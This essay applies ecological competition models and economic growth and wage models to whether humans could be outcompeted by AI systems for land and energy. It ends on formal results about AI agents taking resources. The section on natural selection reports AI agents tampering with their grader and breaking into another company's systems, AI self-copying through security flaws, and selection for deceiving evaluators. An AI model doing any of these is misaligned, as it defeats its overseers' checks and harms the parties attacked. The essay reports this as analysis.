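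Kenya provides a more direct test, because livestock and wild grazers live there side by side. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* uses counts from 1977 to 2016. Over that period, sheep and goats increased by 76 per cent, while 18 common wild species declined by 68 per cent on average. The declines were severe among animals with very different diets and body sizes, including warthogs, lesser kudu and Thomson's gazelles. If livestock had harmed wildlife only by eating their food, the species with the most similar diets to livestock should have declined much more than the others. The pattern suggests that something affected them all, such as habitat loss, though it doesn't rule out hunting or some competition for grass.

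Habitat conversion can't explain the earliest losses. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses DNA to reconstruct the past population sizes of 139 large animal species. Their total mass fell by more than 90 per cent over 50,000 years. Declines were general by 32,000 years ago, well before anyone farmed, and they match the spread of humans better than they match changes in climate, which makes hunting the most obvious explanation.

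An animal can eat almost nothing that humans eat and still depend on the same land. A measure of niche overlap that counts only diet therefore badly understates the danger from a species that reshapes its environment.

### An AI that builds its own power supply

An AI that needs more energy could build power stations instead of taking electricity from humans. This could help or harm humans, depending on what was limiting each side.

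The village and the data centre share 100 megawatt-hours a day from a dam. Suppose the data centre builds a solar farm that adds another 50. The village already has the 10 it needs, so extra power does nothing for it. It is limited by farmland. The solar farm covers roughly 20 hectares, and if the panels go on the village's 25 hectares of fields, the energy supply grows by half but the village can no longer feed itself. If the panels go on a bare hillside, the village loses nothing, and it may be better off if the data centre also uses some of the power to pump water to the fields.

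Kylafis and Loreau's result suggests that the first of these is a real danger. An AI that builds power stations is probably easing its own main shortage, and in their model a competitor that does this grows and puts more pressure on whatever its rival is short of. For humans, that might be land, fresh water or a tolerable climate. If the AI gathered its energy in space, it would not need the fields, at least until it ran short of something on Earth.

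People in South Sudan, by contrast, are short of energy. According to Hamilton, their total energy use is only about 200 watts per person. A large new supply that anyone could use would ease that shortage, so the same power station could help them while doing little for people in Qatar. But if an AI kept all the power for itself, they would be no better off, or worse off if they had come to rely on it.

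The surroundings might also change. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so a large enough supply would warm the planet wherever on Earth the power stations stood. Beavers maintain their ponds because they need them, and frogs benefit. An AI might similarly need cool surroundings for its hardware, which would give it its own reasons to limit the heat. But it wouldn't need breathable air or fertile soil. If it had no other reason to preserve them, it could end up like *Sphagnum*, improving its surroundings for itself until little else could live there.

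## Do the assumptions of ecological models fit AI systems?

Ecological models assume that organisms turn what they consume into more of themselves, as beavers, *Sphagnum* and *Paramecium* do. An AI system consumes electricity, but electricity alone doesn't produce another one. Somebody has to buy more chips and decide to run another copy on them. The models also make other assumptions that fit organisms better than AI, and when one fails, coexistence with humans may become easier or harder.

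### Numbers that grow with consumption

Lo and Zhao define an AI "individual" as the fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a reference model. A large model then counts as several individuals, and a company that doubles its computing power doubles the population. Individuals reproduce when the revenue and attention they bring in lead to the purchase of more computing power.

This seems a reasonable description of commercial AI, but it makes growth depend on owners as well as on resources. Owners might stop expanding while electricity is still plentiful, which would leave more for everyone else. They might also keep an AI system running at a loss. A subsidised consumer could hold a resource at a level too low to sustain its rivals, or to sustain itself without the subsidy.

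AI systems may also have fewer losses to replace. In the earlier example, species B died out because its break-even level, R*, was 0.5, while species A's was 0.25. If B's daily losses fell from 20 per cent of its members to 1 per cent, its R* would fall to about 0.02 and A would die out instead. Chips wear out, but an owner can switch machines off during a shortage and start them again later. People have to eat throughout the shortage, which makes coexistence harder for them.

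A single agent might also control a large share of all AI hardware and act as a whole population. Ordinary populations grow until a shortage stops them, because no individual gains by holding back. A single agent could stop growing earlier without falling behind its neighbours.

Copies of an AI that act as one can also lose a reason to help humans. In Lo and Zhao's model, that reason is that humans restore helpful copies after a shared failure. Suppose such a failure strikes in one AI generation out of 50, and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent in normal times. Suppose also that humans never restore the wrong copies, and that the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as humans can. If copies act independently, then by Lo and Zhao's formula a lineage grows fastest when about 10 per cent of its copies help humans, as insurance against the failure. If all the copies must do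 the same thing, this insurance would slow the growth of every copy, and the lineage grows fastest when none of them help.

### Traits that change slowly

The R* rule treats μ, K and m as constants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar assumption as its benchmark for Darwinian evolution, in which each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the lineages' shares of the population change. AI systems don't fit this assumption well. Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that mutations in DNA are small and random, whereas an AI system might design a successor very different from itself.

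Redesign doesn't guarantee improvement. In the simplest case Harris considers, each program designs exactly one successor, and every successor could be worse than the last. To prove that reproductive success climbs to its highest reachable value, Harris has to add assumptions, including that every program has some minimum chance of starting a line of programs just like itself.

Redesigning AI systems could reduce their niche overlap with humans. If fresh water for cooling ran short, engineers might build data centres that use seawater, which would reduce competition for river water. But designers usually choose inputs because they are cheap, and the cheapest input might be something humans need. For example, an AI system that switched from gas to solar power might need more farmland.

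Humans can't redesign their bodies to keep up. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation, if each cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime, but this assumes a generation could last minutes or less. Even the lower estimate leaves no time for human genes to adapt, though human tools, laws and diets can change faster than genes.

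### Being good at everything

Many ecological models assume that being good at one thing makes a species worse at something else. Finch A was good at finding small seeds and worse at finding large ones, which left enough large seeds for finch B to live on. Suppose a finch as good as A with small seeds and as good as B with large ones replaces A. With N of these finches and no others, both kinds of seed fall to 1 − 2N, so each finch's income is 4 − 8N. Their numbers settle when this income equals 1, at N = 0.375, with both kinds of seed at 0.25. An incoming B would then earn 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 it needs, so it would die out.

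A finch species is unlikely to be best at eating every size of seed, because no beak suits them all equally well. Hendrycks expects AI to face no such limit in thinking and to outperform humans at essentially any task. Even if individual AI systems had to specialise, a varied group of them could cover everything humans do.

Hardware does face trade-offs. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, notes that solar panels work poorly in wet tropical forests, under persistent sea cloud and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for people. The edge of that land might work like a treeline. Trees shade out grass lower down, but they can't live above the treeline, so the grass there gets the light.

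The comparison is imperfect because a tree can't sustain itself above the treeline, whereas a solar panel in a cloudy country still produces electricity. An AI that had covered all the best sites and had a use for more electricity would move on to worse ones as long as a panel there was worth its cost. Bardi grants that panels could still cover the less suitable land, but expects AI to leave it alone mainly because space would be a better place to expand.

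### Recovery from low numbers

A rare competitor can recover only if it can reach the resources its rival leaves unused. A few algae in a lake can do this because the remaining phosphate is in the water around them. But people without access to farmland might starve even when stored grain is plentiful.

Becoming rare might also make things worse for humans. In Lo and Zhao's model, human population growth depends partly on how much AI there is per person. If humans decline while the AI population doesn't, AI's effect on each remaining person grows. Humans also become less able to restore AI systems after failures, so selection favours fewer systems that help them. Suppose 10 per cent of AI activity helps humans, the rest harms them, and AI's influence keeps growing as it becomes more abundant. Humans can then last only if each unit of helpful activity does about nine times as much good as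 a harmful unit does damage.

If AI can't restore itself at all, however, a decline in the human population leaves it more exposed to failures, so it becomes less abundant and the pressure on humans eases. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, such an AI population can't drive human numbers to zero, even if it helps humans too little for their population to grow. In a 2025 paper described by the science news service idw, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that growing interdependence could even turn humans and AI from two competitors into a single unit of natural selection.

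AI would probably recover from low numbers more easily than humans would. One stored file could be enough to start again, as long as working computers and a power supply still existed.

### Planning, space and time

Organisms in these models respond to current conditions without preparing for later ones. In Armstrong and McGehee's model, the weaker predator survived because its rival couldn't make full use of a glut of prey. Planning could make coexistence harder, because an AI that foresaw the next shortage might store the surplus, smooth out the cycle and leave nothing extra for anyone else.

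Foresight could also make coexistence easier, because competitors that look ahead can agree on how to divide resources before either runs short. Humans can plan too, for instance by reserving farmland by law while they still control it. Some conventions for sharing resources may not need planning. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, suggest that a war of attrition, a contest in which each side endures losses until one gives up, might lead humans and AI to such conventions.

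The models usually describe a closed environment, like a tube or a pond. Bardi argues that AI isn't confined in this way, since a solar panel in orbit near the Earth receives 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, while the best sites on the ground average about 200 after losses. But more energy doesn't save the weaker competitor if the stronger one keeps expanding everywhere, so space would help humans only if AI expanded there instead of on Earth.

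Competitive exclusion also takes time, and AI designs, laws and technology might change many times before a slow contest between humans and AI finished. Changing conditions in a lake can prevent exclusion among algae because different conditions favour different species, but there is no similar reason to expect each new generation of AI to give humans a turn as the better competitor. The equations describe where populations end up, but a population can suffer badly long before it gets there.

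| Assumption | Does it hold for AI? | Effect on coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers grow with consumption | Only through investment, by owners or by the AI itself | Easier if investment stops early, harder if AI has few losses to replace |
| Traits change slowly | No | Easier if AI moves to inputs humans don't need, harder if it moves to theirs |
| Skill at one thing costs skill at another | Perhaps not for thinking, but yes for hardware | Probably harder |
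| A rare competitor can recover | Probably for AI, doubtful for humans | Harder, unless AI depends on humans |
| Competitors don't plan ahead | No, for either side | Either |
| The arena is closed | Not if AI can expand into space | Easier only if AI leaves room on Earth |
| There is time to reach equilibrium | Doubtful | Unclear |

### Does natural selection act on AI systems?

The effect of several of these changes depends on what AI systems are like, and some researchers expect natural selection to make them selfish. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, since they differ from each other, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy whatever works.

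Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. For example, one company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, which gives other companies a reason to copy it. People are also less likely to switch off an AI system they depend on daily, so systems that make themselves hard to remove should last longer.

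Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness will necessarily emerge by default. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because people choose which dogs have puppies. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. They could still be dangerous, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

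They also doubt that market competition would override what the breeders want. Air travel and nuclear power became safer while companies competed, because customers and regulators demanded safety. They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that natural selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

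*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, and that the more likely danger is a system that flatters people with unhealthy beliefs. In Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, the researcher Eric Drexler says that developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, so whole AI systems aren't struggling to survive as animals do.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. But they think the comparison with domestic animals is misleading. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them harder to control, but developers are breeding AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control cows. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*,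 they also warn that imperfect control favours AI that can escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

They add that humans and AI share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert some of the resources humans need to survive. This assumes that those resources would limit both humans and AI.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while newer AI agents can write code and use the internet. Boudry also expects defenders to contain feral AI without eliminating it, much as they do with computer viruses. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws without authorisation.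 They also argue that people can test only how a complex AI system behaves, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry answers that people also bred dogs without understanding genes.

Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions don't imply selfishness, but human control is a weaker safeguard than they suggest because breeders can be fooled. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to the reproductive success an AI system gets from its real ability, evolution will favour both ability and deception. Harris recommends objective tests instead of human judgement, but those may not be enough either. Lo and Zhao describe an OpenAI evaluation in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the computer systems of another company, Hugging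 Face.

That incident doesn't show that AI has gone feral, and it is hard to say exactly what would. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable criteria for when a deployed system can evolve. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to any use of biological metaphors for engineered systems, because engineers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is responsible for evolution.

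Domestication might also do little to prevent competition for resources. Cattle and sheep are docile, but they displaced wildlife because their owners wanted more of them. Obedient AI systems could take up land and energy in the same way, leaving less for people who don't own such systems.

### Are copying and variation enough for exclusion?

Bardi makes a much simpler claim, that competitive exclusion, or Gause's law, "requires only replicators with variation and differential persistence". Developers copy AI models, the models vary, and some last longer than others, so the law should apply to them. If that were all exclusion needed, most of the assumptions in the table wouldn't matter.

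Gause's own experiments contradict this. *P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria* both reproduced, and individuals could vary and survive for different lengths of time, but the two species coexisted because they lived largely on different food. Bardi's conditions are close to Lewontin's conditions for when natural selection can occur within a population. Two populations can meet Bardi's conditions without needing the same things.

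The conditions aren't all necessary either. Gause bred his *Paramecium* as pure lines, so each species had little inherited variation, but the differences between the species were enough for *P. caudatum* to decline beside *P. aurelia*. Even natural selection may not need copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to show how selection could work on things that don't reproduce. A single AI system could use up the energy or land that humans need if it kept adding hardware, even without copying itself or changing its design.

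Bardi's essay itself adds the most important missing condition, that the competitors must share a niche. Bardi predicts that humans and AI will mostly live apart and coexist peacefully, but expects AI to mine most of the minerals that humans have left in the ground. Fewer people would remain, recycling metal from the ruins of the previous civilisation, and they might have to go back to farming.

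## Could humans be priced out of resources without a fight?

Moravec expected robot industries to drive humans out by outbidding them for resources, much as *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum* without touching it. This would be exploitation competition through a market. Police and courts wouldn't stop it, because it would be legal.

### What humans and AI systems both buy

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5 per cent of world demand, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). The agency projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 3 per cent. These totals also cover ordinary computing, such as storing photographs and handling card payments.

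Data centres' 3 per cent share of electricity demand leaves plenty for everyone else, but it is growing fast. Their demand rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while total demand rose by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Each AI task needs much less power than it used to, but more people are using AI, and they are using it for tasks that take more energy.

Data centres can take a much larger share of the electricity in a particular place than they do worldwide. The largest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households, according to the IEA. A housing estate and a data centre might compete for the same grid connection even if there were plenty of electricity elsewhere.

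Shortages also hold back AI companies. The IEA reports that supply bottlenecks, including in energy equipment and chip manufacturing, make the fastest near-term growth in data centres less likely.

These shortages should ease if companies invest in more factories and power equipment. JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes things that investment can produce, such as computers and robots, from things it can't, such as land, raw materials and energy. Investment can't increase the total energy the Earth receives from the sun, but most of today's electricity shortages come from a lack of equipment.

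| Resource | What limits supply now | Can investment remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Too few factories | Yes, after a delay |
| Electricity | Grid connections and power equipment | Mostly, until land for power stations runs short |
| Fresh water | Local rivers and groundwater | Partly, since desalination needs energy |
| Land | The area of the Earth | No, except by using space |

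A long delay can still do harm, particularly if AI demand keeps growing faster than factories and grids can expand. But an argument that humans will permanently lose access to what they need has to be based mainly on land and the things that require it, including food.

### How a market divides a fixed supply

Every user of a resource has a highest price it can pay without losing money. As the price rises, the users with the lowest limits drop out first, leaving the buyer that can bear the highest price. This resembles the R* rule in reverse, since the winner in a tube is the species that can live on the least food.

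For example, to use illustrative round numbers, suppose a hectare of wheat brings in $2,000 a year and the farmer spends $1,600 of it on seed, fuel and labour. The farmer can then pay up to $400 in rent. Suppose solar panels on the same hectare would bring in $40,000 a year but cost $37,000 a year to buy and run. The solar company can then pay up to $3,000. The panels bring in 20 times as much revenue, but they cost so much that the solar company can pay only 7.5 times as much rent.

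Solar farms wouldn't necessarily replace all the wheat, because as fields went over to panels, wheat would become scarce and its price would rise. A farmer could match the solar company's $3,000 once the hectare's wheat sold for $4,600, or 2.3 times the original price. If a hectare feeds 20 people, each person's yearly grain bill would rise from $100 to $230.

The farmer can keep growing wheat only if those 20 people can pay enough for it. If they could spend up to $1,000 each on grain, the hectare could stay in wheat until the rent passed $18,400. If they could spend only $200 each, the farmer would have at most $2,400 left for rent, and the land would go to the solar company. Unlike a *Paramecium*, which has to live on the food it catches, a person can use money earned elsewhere to outbid a machine for land. So whether AI could price humans out depends on human incomes as well as AI's demand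 for land.

It isn't certain that AI would raise land prices at all. In the model of Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, people buy three things: goods that automation makes cheap, a fixed good such as land, and everything else. Total spending on land, pS, is its price p times the fixed amount S, and it satisfies

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

where M is total income from sources other than land, qX is total spending on automated goods, and β/γ is how much people like to spend on land for each dollar they spend on everything else.

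Let β/γ be 1 and M be 100. If people spend 40 on automated goods, they spend 60 on land and 60 on everything else. (The total is 160 because landowners also spend the 60 they receive in rent.) If automated goods become so cheap that people spend only 10 on them, land rent rises to 90. But if people respond to lower prices by buying so much more that they spend 60, rent falls to 40. Land rent rises only if automation reduces the total amount people spend on automated goods, leaving them more money to bid for land.

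Demand for food behaves in the first way, since people eat until they are full and spend the rest of their money on other things. Demand for AI may currently be closer to the second. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed in a 2026 interview that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, although newer chips were much better. However, Song's model leaves out the land needed to make automated goods. A data centre with its own solar farm takes up a lot of land, so spending on AI could itself raise the price of land.

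### Trade doesn't guarantee a living

Most people get their money by working. Economists often reassure them that humans will always have something to sell, even if AI becomes better at everything. Their reason is *comparative advantage*. Each side gains by making what it gives up the least to produce and trading for the rest.

Suppose an AI system and a person can each write code or draw up garden plans.

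| Output in one hour | Pages of code | Garden plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose an AI is 1,000 times faster than a person at writing code and 200 times faster at designing gardens. For each garden plan it draws up, the AI gives up 10 pages of code it could have written, but the person gives up only 2. If the person trades plans to the AI's owner for 6 pages each, both come out 4 pages ahead on every plan, so the owner has a reason to give the person work.

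The AI would have to give up 10 pages of output to make a plan, so the owner won't pay a person more for one than those pages are worth. The person draws up half a plan an hour, so an hour of human work is worth at most 5 pages. If the AI costs $1 an hour to run, each page costs a tenth of a cent, and the person earns at most half a cent an hour, or 5 cents for a ten-hour day.

Trade can make both sides better off and still leave one of them starving. In the interview *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek* (2022), Korinek says the theory of comparative advantage predicts gains from exchange, but not terms good enough to live on. *Why I’m worried about job loss* (2026) likewise says the theory makes no predictions about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

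Wages depend heavily on what the AI's time is worth. If that time cost $2,000 an hour, the person in the example could earn up to $10 an hour. A shortage of land or energy might therefore seem to protect workers by making AI expensive to run.

It would also make food expensive. Suppose land were the only scarce input, and an AI could do a person's work using 5 square metres of solar panels. The person needs 500 square metres of wheat. No employer would pay the person more than the rent on 5 square metres, because an AI would do the job for that. The person could therefore rent at most 5 square metres with their wages, a hundredth of what they need, however high or low the rent was.

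### Horses after the tractor

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that humans would lose their importance in production, as horses did in farming when tractors arrived. Korinek (2019) quotes this prediction in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* and says that humans and horses had lived in symbiosis for centuries before tractors.

Comparative advantage applied to horses as well. After the tractor arrived, there must still have been some farm task at which a horse was less hopeless than at others. But if a horse's work saved its owner $3 a day and its keep cost $5, the owner had no reason to replace it when it died. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that we still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work a human can.)

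The decline of horses is a good warning that human wages could fall, but a poorer guide to what would happen to humans afterwards. Unlike horses, humans can own property, vote for pensions and decide whether to have children. They own nearly everything at the moment, so they can live on more than their wages if they keep what they own.

Unlike horses, humans may also be able to sell their own involvement. In the same interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas argues that some customers want a human to be involved for its own sake, for example when a doctor explains a diagnosis. Imas and colleagues offered people an art print and measured how much they would actually pay for it. When only one copy existed, people would pay much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human-made print, but the number of copies didn't affect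 what they would pay for the AI print.

Another economist, Phil Trammell, doubts that such work will sustain wages for everyone. A Mongolian centuries ago might have expected that people with enough horses, yurts and yoghurt would spend all their remaining money on singers. But people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell thinks the same will probably happen again, though he accepts that it might not. AI systems that buy land for their own purposes may also place no value on human singing.

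### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall too low to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and machines, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land would double output, but the amount of land is fixed. If AI does the same work as people, each AI system adds to L, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker, whether human or AI.

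With exponents of 0.6 on labour, 0.3 on capital and 0.1 on land, wages fall by half if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land. Doubling productivity, A, would cancel that drop. If the exponent on land were 0.3 instead of 0.1, wages would fall to about an eighth of their original level.

The formula also assumes that other inputs can substitute for land fairly easily. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, point out that if substitution is harder, land takes a growing share of income as everything else becomes plentiful. Pressure on wages that was mild at first would then increase over time.

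Better technology could outweigh the downward pressure on wages, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett expects this to happen for many years but not forever, because even 1 per cent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think growth will stop eventually, but it has little bearing on this century. His estimate for the next 20 years seems to depend more on the possibility that AI workers will multiply much faster than the railways and factories they need. Wages could then crash, but might recover once construction catches up.

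Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. He also assumes that AI will be able to do all valuable work, so each person's wage depends on the computing power needed to replace them, as in the garden example. But he finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI, even though workers' share of total income would fall towards zero.

The two results differ mainly because Restrepo's model contains no land. In that model, people could always ignore the AI systems and keep producing things for each other as before, so on average they can't end up worse off. If land is fixed, they lose that option because they would have to outbid the AI systems for fields. Restrepo also assumes that computing power can keep growing without limit. His model is probably the better guide while growth in computing stays far from any limit on land or energy,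 and Barnett's becomes more relevant once those limits matter. Even if people are no worse off on average, those whose skills become cheap to replace can lose a lot.

Even a steady wage might not keep people from being priced out. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of workers whose pay buys as many manufactured goods as before but who have to move to the edge of the city because richer people have bid up the price of housing in the centre. They are worse off because land is part of what they consume.

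### Korinek's model

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines as two populations in one economy. This is close to what ecologists do, except that the two populations work, trade and own property. Each population grows if its members receive more than they need to maintain and replace themselves, and shrinks if they receive less. In the simplest version, total output is

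Y = Tᵅ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

where T is a fixed resource such as land, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are how much work each of them does.

Let T be 1 and α be a half, and let a human and a machine do equal work. Suppose a human needs 1 unit of output a year and a machine needs only a quarter of a unit. If we count in millions, a population of humans alone would level off at 1, because output would then be just enough to support them.

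Now suppose machines join the workforce and humans own all the land. The machines live on their wages, so they multiply until the wage falls to a quarter of a unit. At that point, 4 million workers, human and machine, produce 2 million units. Half goes to workers as wages and half to landowners as rent. Humans therefore receive 1 million units of rent plus a quarter of a unit each in wages, which supports 1.33 million of them. That is more humans than before, although a human's wage covers only a quarter of what they need.

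The same method gives the long-run numbers for other divisions of the land.

| Who owns the land | Humans (millions) | Machines (millions) | Share of a human's needs that wages cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with no machines | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Humans, with machines | 1.33 | 2.67 | 25% |
| Half each | 0.93 | 8.72 | 16% |
| Machines | 0 | 16 | 12.5% |

In the last row, humans are free to work and trade, and no one attacks them. They disappear because a wage of an eighth of a unit can't support them. Korinek argues that an economy doesn't depend on people to buy its products, because machines can produce things for each other.

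Even if humans own everything in this model, a machine benefits them only if it adds more to output than its upkeep uses. In this example, a machine that needed more than half a unit would use more than it added to the 1 million humans' output, so humans would do best without any machines.

Korinek also considers what happens in the general model if machines keep getting more productive. Human numbers and wages fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

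- Machines have no property rights, so humans receive all the income from the fixed resources.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources needed to make what humans consume.
- Machines can't do without some product that requires human labour.

The second condition is the economic counterpart of low niche overlap. Cheap energy in space wouldn't satisfy it if machines still competed for farmland. The third condition resembles the situation of Lo and Zhao's AI lineages, which need humans to restore them after failures. It would no longer hold once machines could do that work themselves.

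The first condition seems stricter than necessary, because humans need to keep a share of the land but don't need to own everything. In the simple version above, if humans keep half the land and machines become four times as productive, the human population grows from 0.93 million to about 3.2 million because the rent on human land rises.

Humans may find it difficult to keep that share. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, notes that machines could accumulate resources legally by being more productive and more patient than humans, or illegally by force. Some people recommend letting AI systems own property to avoid a fight, but in this model those property rights could also lead to humans losing their land peacefully.

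Korinek and Stiglitz describe how the process might look to people living through it. At first, AI systems would mostly use things that few people need for themselves, such as silicon, and humanity as a whole would gain a lot from trade. As AI systems multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy. The human population could then fall without starvation, because people might decide that they couldn't afford two children given the cost of housing and education.

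### Living on something other than wages

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off anyway, because they will have income from investments. The essay comes from Mechanize, an AI company with an obvious interest in people not worrying about automation. But the reasoning is sound for anyone who owns enough investments.

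Song's model shows how much land ownership could matter. If everyone has the same tastes and splits spending equally between land and other non-automated goods, a group's share of land use is the average of its share of land ownership and its share of all other purchasing power left after buying automated goods. Suppose humans own half the land but have only 1 per cent of the other purchasing power. They would use 25.5 per cent of the land and rent out the rest of what they own. If they owned no land, they would use 0.5 per cent.

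Humans as a group own half the land in this example, but a particular person may own none. Most people would still depend on how the owners' wealth reached them.

People might also sell their land. Korinek and Stiglitz expect them to be tempted because humans may be less patient than AI systems, and because AI systems could earn more from the land and so offer more for it. They suggest a human "reservation", in which people could use their share of land but not sell it to AI systems. Because people use energy up, they would instead need a permanent right to a certain amount of it each year.

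A reservation that provided only a bare diet wouldn't have to be large. If wheat yields were good everywhere, each person would need 500 square metres, so 8 billion people would need 4 million square kilometres, or about 3 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land. A decent diet, homes and countryside would take several times as much.

Governments could instead tax rents and share out the money. Most taxes discourage people from producing whatever is taxed, but a tax on land rent doesn't reduce the amount of land. In the wheat example, competition from solar panels raised the rent by $2,600 a hectare and the grain bill by $130 for each of 20 people, which also comes to $2,600. Taxing away the extra rent and giving it to those people would exactly cover the increase in their grain bills. For this reason, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if governments can tax such rents, technology that replaces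 workers needn't leave anybody worse off.

AI profits are another possible source of money. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that these profits could pay, without new taxes or jobs, for a basic income worth 11 per cent of a country's output once AI systems were about five to six times as productive as existing automation. Whether people could live on it would depend on prices. If food and housing prices rose faster than the economy, a payment that grew with the economy would buy less of both. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want any guaranteed income to keep pace with the prices of land and energy.

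Imas worries that people who depend on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever was in power. Giving everyone shares in companies would make their income harder to take away, though it is hard to know in advance which companies will end up with the wealth. Starting everyone with equal shares also wouldn't prevent a slower problem that Patel and Trammell raise, in which anyone who never tires of accumulating capital saves more than everyone else and eventually owns most of it.

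These protections also depend on powerful AI systems respecting human property and laws. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge this assumption in a footnote, but it is a big one, because a reservation that nobody could defend would last only as long as the AI systems chose to leave it alone.

More resources would help for a while. Solar power contributed the most to growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Korinek and Stiglitz think AI might remove one shortage after another, eventually by collecting energy from beyond the Earth.

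But a larger supply doesn't save the losing side in Korinek's model, just as it didn't save *P. caudatum*. If the land doubles while machines own all of it, the number of machines doubles to 32 million and the human wage stays at an eighth of a unit. If humans own half of the doubled land, the human population doubles too. New supply could also protect wages if it grew faster than the machines could multiply. That may be possible while building an AI system still takes scarce chips and years of construction.

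## Would a powerful AI leave humans enough?

A human reservation could survive beside a powerful AI if the AI's demand for resources levelled off while there was still enough land left for humans. The ecologists' equations include this kind of self-limitation, but we can't use ecology to predict whether an AI would limit itself, because that depends on its goals.

### Taking from a region it doesn't care about

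Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put Omohundro's argument about resources into mathematical form. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At every step, an agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions use up resources, such as energy or equipment, and some produce them. Regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the feasible plan with the highest total.

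Suppose humans live in one region and the agent is *indifferent* to it, meaning the agent values every possible state of the region equally. The agent may still have a reason to act there if it can gain resources to use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and yields some new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but eventually collect more. A *free lunch* is a plan that yields new resources without borrowing any.

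Under Theorem 1, if an agent has an optimal plan that leaves enough resources unused to carry out a "cheap lunch" in the human region, then at least one optimal plan takes something from that region, but the agent might just as well follow another optimal plan that takes nothing.

Under Theorem 2, an optimal agent won't leave the human region alone if the resources there are useful enough. Suppose a cheap lunch in the region would supply the resources for a plan worth more than the highest total the agent can reach elsewhere without taking anything from the region. Then every optimal plan takes something from it.

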